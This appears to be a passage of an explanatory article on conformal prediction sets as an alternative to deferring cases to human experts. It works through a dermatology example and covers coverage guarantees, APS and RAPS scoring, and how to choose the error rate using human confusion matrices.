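# Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage as an alternative to deferring cases to humans

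## Deferring a case and offering a set of answers

A prediction set is a list of possible answers that a machine-learning model returns for a single case. It may contain one answer, several, all of them or none. The designer chooses in advance how often the list should contain the true answer, for example in 90% of cases. A statistical method called conformal prediction then sets the cut-off for including an answer. Researchers have proposed prediction sets to help people who work with a model, such as doctors or image annotators. The older arrangement is deferral, in which the model gives no answer when its confidence is low and a human takes over the case.

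### One photograph, three outputs

Suppose a clinic photographs a dark patch of skin, and four diagnoses are possible: melanoma, an ordinary mole, seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless waxy growth) and basal cell carcinoma (a slow-growing cancer). The clinic runs the photograph through a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by experts to sort cases into a fixed set of labels. The classifier computes a number between 0 and 1 for each label, and the numbers add up to 1. Here they might be 0.46 for melanoma, 0.41 for a mole, 0.10 for keratosis and 0.03 for carcinoma.

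People usually call these numbers predicted probabilities. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that nothing guarantees such scores are reliable, since a model may have fitted its training examples too closely. Unless someone has checked, we can't assume that 46 of every 100 patches with a score of 0.46 are melanomas.

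The system can use the four numbers to produce three kinds of output. It can return the top label, melanoma, or the set "melanoma or mole", which leaves out the two low-scoring labels, or it can defer by sending the photograph to a dermatologist without suggesting a label. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, describe an assistant with the same three outputs and argue that the choice among them should depend on what the designers know about the expert's abilities.

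### How deferral divides the work

A deferral rule assigns each case either to the model, whose answer then stands, or to the human. The simplest rule needs only the model's top probability and a penalty for deferring. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a deferral has a penalty of c. If the top label has probability p, accepting it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the system should defer when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when p is below 1 − c. If c is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so the skin photograph, whose top label has probability 0.46, goes to the dermatologist. Chow studied classifiers with such a "reject" option in 1970, and *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) credits Bartlett and Wegkamp with a rigorous theory of the version with an explicit penalty for deferring.

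*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studies a system for filtering out empty pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model gave each picture a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an animal, and the system deferred to a human when the score fell between two thresholds. One can set the thresholds by trying every pair on a grid and keeping the pair that gives the human and the model together the highest accuracy, subject to a cap on the share of deferred pictures. On past data, a single human was right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Because they did not always err on the same pictures, a perfect allocation between them would have reached 99.4%. With 1% of pictures deferred, people would check about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000, which would take roughly three hours at most instead of 302.

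Deferring whenever the model's confidence falls below a threshold doesn't account for the human's accuracy, which may be no better on the cases that are hard for the model. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, addressed this by introducing "learning to defer". The model either predicts or outputs PASS, and training optimises the accuracy of the whole system, counting the human's answers on the passed cases. Such a system can pass a case on which the model is fairly confident if the human is more likely to be right. A 2023 result showed that finding the best linear classifier and deferral rule together is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every instance.

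### What the human loses

However well the rule works, the dermatologist receives only a photograph. Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, object that the expert must decide deferred cases "entirely unassisted". In the skin example, the model has nearly ruled out keratosis and carcinoma, but it defers the case because it cannot separate the other two diagnoses, and the dermatologist does not learn what it has ruled out.

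In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) define the value of the lost information in a given case as the human's expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it. This value can be negative, as in the Serengeti study, where Bondi and colleagues showed 198 participants pictures on which the system had deferred. The pictures were hard, and the researchers had picked them so that the model was wrong on half. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when a message told them only that the model had deferred. Showing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. On the pictures that the model had got wrong, the accuracy of participants who saw only its prediction fell to 41.9%, worse than guessing.

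Withholding a prediction can itself affect decisions, though. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have three causes in any combination, each with its own treatment. Without any model, the clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time. When the screen withheld the model's prediction for a condition and said that the model "defers to you", they failed 42% of the time. Overall accuracy was 62% without a model, 55% with deferral and 50% when clinicians saw the wrong predictions, so deferral undid part of the harm from those predictions (the gap between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant). The researchers suspect that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Predictions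 for the other conditions stayed on the screen, which may have drawn attention away from the withheld one. Most evaluations of deferral are simulations that assume people treat a deferred case exactly as they would have treated it alone, and this experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption.

One remedy is to give the human some help with the deferred case. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without a model's assistance. Their system could answer automatically, defer without guidance, or defer with the model's guidance. It reached 97.5% accuracy, against 92.0% for ordinary deferral, which did no better than the model alone. The researchers pooled up to ten radiologists into one statistical composite, so the 97.5% figure does not describe what any actual radiologist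 would achieve.

None of these experiments used a prediction set, but they suggest that a useful aid for hard cases would tell the human which answers the model has ruled out, without steering them toward a single doubtful label. A list of two out of four possible diagnoses does this.

### Sets as a wider version of deferral

The effect of a prediction set on the dermatologist depends on whether she must choose from it. Under restricted choice she must, while under free choice she sees the set but may give any answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, call these the strict and lenient versions of a system. With restricted choice, she doesn't have to decide when to trust the model, but she is certain to be wrong whenever the set lacks the true answer. Free choice lets her answer such cases correctly, provided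 she can recognize them.

With four labels there are sixteen possible sets. Under restricted choice they run from full automation to full deferral.

| Diagnoses in the set | Number of such sets | Position of the dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | No answer available; the system can reopen all four |
| One | 4 | The answer is fixed, as in automation |
| Two | 6 | She decides between two |
| Three | 4 | She works with one diagnosis excluded |
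| Four | 1 | Nothing is excluded, as in deferral |

Deferral is a special case of offering prediction sets. It uses only five of the sixteen possible sets: the four single answers and the full list. Prediction sets add the ten sets of two or three answers. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* that, for some classifiers and some kinds of data, the best version of their set-based system coincides with the best division of cases between model and human, because the best sets then contain either one label or every label.

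Prediction sets add nothing to deferral when a task has only two labels, such as deciding whether a picture contains an animal. A set with one label is a single answer, and a set with both leaves the whole decision to the human. More labels leave more room for useful sets. Consistent with this, the average relative gain in the expert's accuracy in simulations by Straitouri and colleagues rose from about 48% with ten labels to about 69% with a hundred. Those experts were mathematical models of human choice, so the trend is more informative than the percentages.

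The two ends of the table are close to automation and deferral but not identical to them. A set with one answer, a singleton, still goes to the dermatologist and takes some of her time unless the clinic accepts singletons without review. Under free choice, it is only a strong recommendation. At the other end, a full list means that the model could not exclude any answer, though the clinicians in the respiratory study show that people may read more into such a list than its designers intended. Sets built from the model's scores get longer where the model is unsure, whereas a learned deferral rule can also take the human's strengths into account. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) makes a similar distinction between deferral, which allocates cases between models and experts, and sets, which serve as advice to an expert. Both can also appear in the same list of options,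 as in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (2023), which describes earlier systems by the actions available to them, such as deferring or showing a conformal set.

### Coverage, error rate and set size

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. The designer controls it by choosing the error rate α, the allowed share of cases in which the set omits the true answer. An error rate of 0.1 gives a target coverage of 0.9, so about nine in ten sets should include the true diagnosis over many photographs. This average does not guarantee coverage for any particular photograph.

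A system that always lists all four diagnoses has 100% coverage but is no use, so set size, the number of answers in the set, also matters. Requiring higher coverage makes sets larger. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, describe this trade-off with three sets for the same case: a "casual" one at 80% confidence, a "confident" one at 95% and a "highly confident" one at 99%. Each set contains the one before it.

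Their results on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service illustrate this. For one clearly written 6, the set at 99% confidence contained only the 6. Another 6 looked unlike anything in the training data. Its set was empty at 95% confidence, and at 99% it contained only 2 and 4. The error rate permits such misses. The empty set was at least a warning sign. Because an empty set cannot contain the true answer, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that the system may then let the expert choose from all the labels.

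The size of a prediction set depends heavily on the model. Babbar and colleagues used a classifier that was right on about 65% of everyday images in a hundred categories, and one standard conformal method produced sets of more than 15 labels for a fifth of the images. A set that large may have excellent coverage, but it is of little use to a person in a hurry.

### Where the idea came from

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999. An early version appeared in 1998 in *Learning by Transduction*, by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. The method tried both possible labels on a new example, measured how strange the data would look in each case, and reported a single label with a degree of confidence, not yet a set of labels. In a test on telling handwritten 2s from 7s, the confidence was typically 90% to 95%. In 2002 Vovk and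 Gammerman, with Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou, introduced the variant that most people now use, which needs less computation because it trains the model once and keeps some labelled cases aside. Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003, while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Gammerman.

For most of this history, researchers judged prediction sets by coverage and size alone. Babbar and colleagues found no earlier work on conformal prediction that involved experts or examined whether the sets were useful to them. In 2022, Straitouri and colleagues designed a system with restricted choice and tested it on simulated experts. The same year, Babbar and colleagues allowed free choice and tested conformal sets with real participants, 30 of them in a first study. A year later, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested both rules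 with 2,751 people. The evidence on how people use these sets is therefore only a few years old, although the mathematics dates back more than two decades.

### What the designer has to settle

A clinic that chooses prediction sets over plain deferral has to answer several design questions. How can it build sets that contain the true diagnosis at a chosen rate from scores that can't be taken at face value? What should that rate be, given that higher coverage means longer lists for the dermatologist? May she give an answer outside the set? How can the clinic avoid sets that lead her to miss a diagnosis she would have got right alone? Do people decide better with a set they are free to ignore? Does the coverage hold for a single patient, for patients with darker skin, or for photographs from a new camera? Would the probabilities help her more than a list? Which photographs should reach her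 with one answer, which with a set, and which with neither?

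## Building a set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate

The clinic's classifier gave the dark patch a probability of 0.46 for melanoma, and the clinic has no reason yet to believe that number. The clinic can still build a list with known coverage by checking the classifier's output on past photographs whose diagnosis is certain. Suppose the classifier gave the true diagnosis a probability of at least 0.15 on nine in ten of those photographs. Listing every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15 would then have included the true one nine times in ten, even if 0.15 is meaningless as a probability. Split conformal prediction, the variant from 2002, chooses the cutoff this way, with a small correction so that the coverage also holds for the next patient.

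### The procedure

Angelopoulos and Bates give it in four steps, which for the clinic look like this:

1. Set aside n labelled photographs that the classifier never saw in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Run each of them through the classifier and note p, the probability it assigned to the true diagnosis. Record s = 1 − p. This is the nonconformity score, and it is high when the classifier gave the truth little chance.
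3. Choose the error rate α, sort the n scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. The half-brackets mean "round up to a whole number".
4. For a new photograph, compute 1 − p for every diagnosis and list each one that scores at or below q.

Suppose the clinic has only 19 calibration photographs and wants an error rate of 0.1. Their scores, from smallest to largest, might be 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.13, 0.17, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.59, 0.67, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.93. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.85. The list therefore includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. The table shows the results of this cut-off for the dark patch and three other photographs.

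| Photograph | Probabilities, highest first | Scores | Diagnoses listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.94, 0.97, 0.99 | 1 |
| Dark patch | 0.46, 0.41, 0.10, 0.03 | 0.54, 0.59, 0.90, 0.97 | 2 |
| Faint patch | 0.48, 0.30, 0.16, 0.06 | 0.52, 0.70, 0.84, 0.94 | 3 |
| Blurred photograph | 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.72, 0.78, 0.80 | 4 |

The clinic set only one number, but the lists range from one diagnosis to all four. Lowering the error rate to 0.05 moves the position to 19 and the threshold to 0.93, which adds keratosis to the list for the dark patch.

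The calibration photographs have to be new to the classifier. A classifier fits its training photographs closely, so its scores on them are too low, and a threshold taken from them would produce lists that leave out the right answer too often. However, cases held back for calibration can't be used to improve the classifier. Full conformal prediction, the older form, uses every case for both purposes, but it has to retrain the model for each possible answer, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. In *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) propose a compromise, which is to train several models, each on part of the data, and score every case with a model that did not train on it. The guaranteed minimum coverage then drops from 1 − α to slightly below 1 − 2α, or roughly 80% for a clinic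 that asked for 90%. In their experiments, coverage was still typically 1 − α or higher.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the procedure places no restriction on how the classifier's training data relate to the calibration data. A clinic can therefore buy a classifier trained on another country's patients and calibrate it on its own patients.

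### Why the guarantee holds

The proof's only assumption about the data is that they are exchangeable. The 19 calibration photographs and the next patient's photograph, each paired with its true diagnosis, are exchangeable if no reordering of the twenty pairs would change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, and so do draws without replacement from a finite set of records, even though those draws are not independent. Training ended before calibration began, so each photograph's score depends only on the photograph and its diagnosis, which makes the twenty scores exchangeable too.

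The next patient's true diagnosis has a score, s₂₀, which the clinic cannot compute because it does not know the diagnosis. The list will contain that diagnosis exactly when s₂₀ is at or below the threshold. We assume for now that no two scores are equal. Exchangeability then makes s₂₀ equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest) among the twenty scores. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the other nineteen scores, so s₂₀ is at or below it exactly when its rank is 18 or less. The list therefore contains the true diagnosis with probability 18/20, or 90%.

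With n calibration cases, the same argument gives a probability of k/(n + 1). Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, coverage is at least 1 − α. Rounding up adds less than 1, so coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). With 500 calibration cases, it exceeds the target by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The upper bound on coverage depends on the scores being distinct. Ties can push coverage far above the target, but never below it. If a classifier gives each of the four diagnoses a probability of 0.25 on every photograph, all its scores are 0.75, the threshold is 0.75, and every list contains all four diagnoses, so coverage is 100%. Adding a tiny random amount to each score breaks the ties and restores the bound.

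The rank argument also explains the n + 1 in the formula. For a clinic with ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula selects the 10th smallest score. The new score then has ten favourable ranks out of eleven, so coverage is 91%. Without the + 1, the clinic would use the 9th smallest score, because 90% of ten is nine, and coverage would be only 82%. With eight cases, the formula selects the 9th smallest score, which does not exist. The convention, which Hullman and colleagues follow, is to set the threshold to infinity and list every answer. Lists can therefore leave answers out only with at least nine calibration cases for an error rate of 0.1, and at least 99 for an error rate of 0.01.

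The proof relies only on exchangeability, so it needs no assumptions about the classifier's accuracy or what skin photographs look like. Exchangeability can fail, for instance when the clinic changes its camera. The clinic can also lose the guarantee by using the calibration set to choose a model. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe someone who compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with fewer errors there, and then computes the threshold from the same cases. The chosen model may have done better partly by luck on those cases, so its scores there can be lower than its scores on new ones. Comparing the models on separate cases avoids the problem.

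The proof also works without a short list of labels. When the answer is a number, such as the depth of a lesion in millimetres, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the truth, and the set is the interval extending q on either side of the prediction. For free text, systems can sample answers from a language model and score them by similarity in meaning. According to *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), the guarantee then covers the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. The samples may include no correct answer, so the method in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees coverage only for error rates above a certain minimum.

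### How far one calibration set can stray

The 90% in the guarantee is an average over both which patient comes next and which photographs happened to land in the calibration set. The clinic draws its calibration set only once, which fixes the threshold at 0.85. Its long-run coverage is then the share of future patients whose true diagnosis scores 0.85 or less. The clinic will not know whether that share is, for example, 94% or 83%.

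Vovk first derived the exact distribution of this long-run coverage. For each calibration score, some share of the population scores at or below it. If the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties, each share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The long-run coverage is the k-th smallest of these n shares, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the rank argument. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

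For α = 0.1, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points with 100 calibration cases and about 1 point with 1,000. Halving the spread takes four times as many cases. Nineteen cases are enough for a valid guarantee, but the standard deviation is then 6.5 points. About one in twelve clinics that calibrated on 19 photographs would have long-run coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend around 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

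A clinic that wants more than a guarantee on average can require, say, a 90% chance that its own calibration set yields coverage of at least 90%. The same Beta distribution can be used to calculate the margin this requires. With 1,000 calibration cases, the clinic would use the 913th smallest score instead of the 901st, which amounts to aiming for average coverage of about 91.2%. This stronger guarantee requires independent draws, not just exchangeability.

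Audits add further noise. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the distribution of the coverage observed on a finite batch of new cases. If the clinic calibrates on 1,000 photographs and then checks its lists against the next 100 confirmed diagnoses, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 points, nearly all of it from the small batch. Finding the true diagnosis in 86 of the 100 lists would not indicate a fault.

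Hullman and colleagues warn that people misread this guarantee as they misread confidence intervals, by taking 90% to be the chance that the particular list in front of them contains the right answer. Some applied papers even describe such sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients.

### Three ways to score an answer

Any score gives valid coverage, but the choice of score determines how long the lists are and how the misses are distributed between easy and hard cases. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call this choice the most important decision in the method.

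The score in the worked example, one minus the probability, is called LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier". Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that, if the probabilities are correct, listing every label whose probability is above a single cut-off gives the smallest average set size of any rule with the same coverage. Each label adds one to the size of a set, but more probable labels add more coverage, so choosing the most probable labels across all cases reaches a given coverage with the fewest labels.

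These short lists are less reliable for hard cases. Suppose a classifier choosing among ten diagnoses gives one of them a probability of 0.28 and each of the other nine 0.08. With a cut-off of 0.15, the list contains only the top diagnosis. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, that list is wrong 72% of the time, and to the dermatologist it looks the same as the confident single answer for a clear photograph. Average coverage still meets the target because the top label is almost certainly correct in easy cases.

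Romano and colleagues designed a score to prevent this, and the lists it produces are called adaptive prediction sets, or APS. A label's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it. For the faint patch in the table, the four scores are 0.48, 0.78, 0.94 and 1.00. The clinic recomputes its calibration scores in the same way and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, as before. If the threshold were 0.95, the faint patch would keep its three diagnoses, and the photograph with ten possible diagnoses would get a list of nine, which accurately reflects the classifier's high uncertainty about it.

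If the probabilities are correct, APS gives the smallest sets that keep the coverage level for every kind of case. Romano and colleagues tested this on simulated data with ten labels, where they knew the true probabilities and could look for the part of the data with the worst coverage. When both methods used the true probabilities, APS kept its 90% coverage even there, while a single probability cut-off fell well short. The APS sets were slightly larger.

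With real classifiers and many labels, APS can produce sets much larger than necessary. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) tested APS on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. With the most accurate classifier they used, the average set held 19.7 labels at 90% coverage. Always offering the top two or three labels achieved the same coverage with an average of 2.42. The APS sets were so large because the classifier gives hundreds of categories tiny probabilities, and the order of those categories is mostly a matter of chance. When the true label of a calibration image ranks far down among them, its score is close to 1. If that happens often enough, the threshold rises, and for any image that is not clear-cut, APS then has to add many very unlikely labels before the running total reaches the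 threshold.

Regularised APS (RAPS) produces smaller sets by adding a penalty to labels far down the ranking. The designer chooses how many top places carry no penalty and sets a penalty λ for each place beyond them. If the first two places carry no penalty and λ is 0.1, the label in fifth place has 0.3 added to its running total. The same penalties apply during calibration, so the coverage guarantee still holds. On ImageNet, RAPS reduced the average set for the same classifier from 19.7 labels to 2.00.

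Too heavy a penalty brings back the uneven coverage that APS was meant to fix. Using another classifier and exempting the first five labels from the penalty, Angelopoulos and colleagues grouped the ImageNet photographs by set size and measured coverage in each group. With no penalty, sets of more than 100 labels contained the truth 97% of the time and sets of at most one label 88% of the time. A penalty of λ = 1 eliminated all sets of more than six labels, but coverage was then 83% for sets of four to six labels and 93% for sets of at most one. Values of λ between 0.001 and 0.01 gave more even coverage. The designer can choose λ on separate data to make coverage as equal as possible across set sizes. This seems a better aim than the smallest average size, which favours easy cases, when a person will read the length of the list as a sign of how doubtful the case is.

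### How a set comes out empty

With four diagnoses, the most probable one always has a probability of at least 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.15 never leaves a list empty. A better classifier could produce empty lists because its cut-off could be higher. If it gave the true diagnosis such high probabilities that the 18th smallest calibration score was 0.40, the cut-off would be 0.60. A photograph whose two highest probabilities were 0.46 and 0.41, as before, would then get an empty list. Sadinle and colleagues find that empty sets arise when the classes are easy to tell apart for the coverage demanded, or when a case resembles none of the known classes. In the first situation, the clinic could set a lower error rate.

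They describe two ways to fill the gap. The quick one is to give the most probable label whenever the list is empty. The other lowers the cut-offs step by step, adding as few labels as possible, until every case has at least one. They prefer the second where finding ambiguous cases matters, because it may give two labels to a case that had none. Both methods only add labels, so neither can reduce coverage.

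APS, by contrast, produces empty sets on the clearest photographs. If the threshold is 0.95 and the top diagnosis has a probability of 0.97, even that diagnosis scores too high to be included. The original method decides at random whether to include such borderline labels. In an example from Romano and colleagues, three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target coverage is 50%. Always returning the top label would exceed the target, so the method returns it five times in six and an empty set otherwise, which makes the coverage exactly 50%. This is statistically sound but unhelpful to a dermatologist, who could get different lists for the same photograph on different runs. Angelopoulos and Bates always include the label at which the running total crosses the threshold, so every list has at least one entry, though lists are somewhat longer.

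### What a weak classifier costs

The proof doesn't assume that the classifier is accurate, so the 90% coverage guarantee holds even for a useless classifier. If the scores are pure noise, each of the four diagnoses, including the correct one, has a 90% chance of scoring at or below the threshold and making the list. The list therefore contains the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, but it holds 3.6 diagnoses on average.

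Less extreme weakness in a classifier lengthens the lists by raising the threshold. A poor classifier often gives the true diagnosis a low probability, which fills the calibration set with high scores. If the 18th smallest of the 19 scores had been 0.95 instead of 0.85, every diagnosis with a probability of 0.05 or more would qualify, and the list for the faint patch would include all four. Overconfidence also raises the threshold. If a classifier gets a fifth of its cases wrong and gives the true diagnosis almost no probability in those cases, its threshold is close to 1 and its lists include nearly every diagnosis.

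The table shows how large the prediction sets were in ImageNet experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues. The target coverage was 90%, and APS and RAPS came within about 0.1 percentage points of it in every case. The last row shows the best classifier on ImageNet-V2, a second collection of photographs on which it is less accurate, after calibration on photographs from that collection.

| Classifier | Accuracy of its top label | Average set size, APS | Average set size, RAPS |
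|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt101 | 79.3% | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet152 | 78.3% | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| ShuffleNet | 69.4% | 31.9 | 5.05 |
| ResNeXt101 on ImageNet-V2 | 67.8% | 50.8 | 6.18 |

Under RAPS, a loss of ten points in accuracy more than doubles the number of labels a person has to read. Set size follows accuracy less closely under APS, where the most accurate classifier produces sets nearly twice as large as the runner-up's, because noise among the improbable labels affects set size as much as accuracy does. These classifiers are old, and current ones would produce smaller sets, but the relation between accuracy and set size still matters to a clinic choosing a system. Any vendor can promise 90% coverage for any product, so the clinic should ask how large the sets are for its own patients.

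## Choosing the error rate by weighing coverage, set size and human effort

The conformal procedure works with any error rate, and nothing in it favours the customary 0.1. A clinic that wants more correct diagnoses has to ask how its dermatologist will do with the lists that each rate produces. Under restricted choice, where she must answer from the list, her accuracy is a product of two numbers:

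accuracy = coverage × pick rate

The pick rate is how often she chooses the true diagnosis when the list contains it. When the list does not contain it, any choice she makes is wrong.

### The trade between coverage and pick rate

A lower error rate raises coverage but makes the lists longer. Longer lists usually lower the pick rate, which is how often the person picks the right answer when it is on the list, because they contain more wrong answers. The photographs that only the longer lists cover are also ones on which the classifier did badly, and these are often hard for people too. If the person happens to find them easy, the pick rate can rise instead.

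The table works through three error rates with invented numbers.

| Error rate | Coverage | Pick rate | Accuracy | Mean set size | Accuracy minus 0.10 per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.784 | 3.0 | 0.484 |
| 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.837 | 1.8 | 0.657 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.808 | 1.2 | 0.688 |

An error rate of 0.07 gives the highest accuracy. Lowering the error rate from 0.15 to 0.07 raises coverage by 9% and lowers the pick rate by only 5%, which is worthwhile. Lowering it further to 0.02 raises coverage by another 5% but lowers the pick rate by 11%.

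The last column adds a penalty of 0.10 per label for the work of considering it. The smallest sets are then best, as they are with any penalty above about 0.05. Whether such a penalty is reasonable depends on the job. Compared with an error rate of 0.07, a rate of 0.15 gives the dermatologist 60 fewer labels to consider per 100 patients but leads to about three more wrong diagnoses. If each label takes her 15 seconds, she saves 15 minutes. A skin clinic would surely reject that tradeoff, but a company that pays people to tag holiday photographs might accept it.

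The best error rate also depends on the person using the prediction set. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. An "expert verifier" always recognises the true answer when it is in the set, so her accuracy equals coverage and a larger set can only help her. A "random guesser" picks a label from the set at random. If the classifier's probabilities are correct, the guesser's accuracy is the average probability of the labels in the set, which is highest when the set holds only the most probable label. Real experts fall between the two. In simulations by Straitouri and colleagues, more accurate experts did best with lower error rates and larger sets.

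### Predicting the pick rate from unaided mistakes

The clinic could look for the best error rate by trial, but the dermatologist would have to read many photographs at every rate. Straitouri and colleagues instead predict the results from the mistakes she makes without a list.

Only m error rates need comparing when there are m calibration cases, because the threshold is always one of the m calibration scores. With the clinic's 19 photographs, these rates are 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95. A rate in between, such as 0.07, gives the same sets as 0.05.

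The method predicts the pick rate from the expert's confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each answer, working alone, for each true label. Suppose that when a patient has melanoma, she answers melanoma in 60% of cases, mole in 20%, keratosis in 15% and carcinoma in 5%. The list "melanoma or mole" rules out two of these answers. A multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options, divides the freed 20% between the remaining answers in proportion to their original shares:

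pick rate = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75

Adding keratosis to the list lowers the pick rate to 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, and listing all four diagnoses returns it to 0.60. The list "melanoma or carcinoma" also has two labels, but its pick rate is 0.60/0.65, or 0.92, because she seldom confuses those two. In the model's original form, each answer has a utility u, and the chance of choosing it is proportional to eᵘ. Setting u to the logarithm of the confusion rate gives the division above.

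The method searches for the best error rate using a second batch of labelled cases. For each candidate error rate, it builds a set for every case and records the predicted pick rate if the set contains the true label, or zero otherwise. The average is an estimate of coverage times pick rate. The method subtracts a margin for sampling error from each average and keeps the candidate with the highest result.

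With m cases in the batch, the margin is √(ln(m/δ)/2m), where δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. If the logit model is right, accuracy at the chosen rate is within two margins of the best available with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is loose, since two margins come to 12.5 percentage points with 1,200 cases and δ = 0.1. In simulations, the search did much better than the bound guarantees. Accuracy rose steadily with the error rate up to a peak and then fell, and the search chose a rate close to the peak. The average benefit was almost the same with 160 cases as with 1,200.

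### Gains for simulated experts

Straitouri and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks with ten labels, pairing experts and classifiers of different ability. The table shows the experts' accuracy when they used the prediction sets.

| Expert alone | With a 30% classifier | With a 50% classifier | With a 70% classifier | With a 90% classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 58% | 75% | 91% |
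| 50% | 55% | 68% | 80% | 93% |
| 70% | 72% | 79% | 87% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

Experts and classifiers improved most on the better of the two when they were equally accurate. An expert and a classifier that were each right half the time reached 68% accuracy together. An expert with 90% accuracy gained nothing from a classifier with 30% accuracy, but also lost nothing, because the search can always choose long lists.

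The next test used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories with about 50 human answers for each. People alone were right 94.7% of the time, and three classifiers were right between 92.8% and 96.4% of the time. With prediction sets that vary in length, people's estimated accuracy was between 98.7% and 99.0%, which would remove about four in five of their mistakes. The best top-k sets, which have the same length for every photograph, did less well, at 96.7% to 98.0%.

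However, no person used any of these sets. The human answers in CIFAR-10H supplied only the confusion matrix. The simulated expert's choices came from the same logit model that the search used to predict them, which favours the method.

That model assumes that the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on what else is on the list. The dermatologist in the example would favor melanoma over mole by three to one on every list that contains both. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and many experiments have found exceptions to it. Straitouri and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters. In the most severe version of their test, a shorter list helped the simulated expert only if it contained a single label. The expert still did better with the lists than alone on CIFAR-10H, because the classifiers were accurate enough to produce many lists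 containing only the correct label.

People's real choices are a better test of the logit model. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) compared the model's predictions with answers that people had given from conformal sets at every possible error rate. The model tended to overestimate people's accuracy, but its predictions rose and fell with the error rate as their actual accuracy did. It therefore seems better suited to choosing an error rate than to forecasting how accurate the dermatologist will be. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez later avoided the model by learning the error rate from real users' answers.

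*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) uses confusion matrices in the same way for a team, to decide which of several experts should see a case. It assumes the experts' answers are independent, which is doubtful for photographs that are hard for everyone.

### What tuning does to the coverage guarantee

The proof of the coverage guarantee assumes that the clinic fixes the threshold's position in the ranking before it sees the calibration scores. If the clinic uses those scores to search over error rates, they influence the position and the assumption no longer holds.

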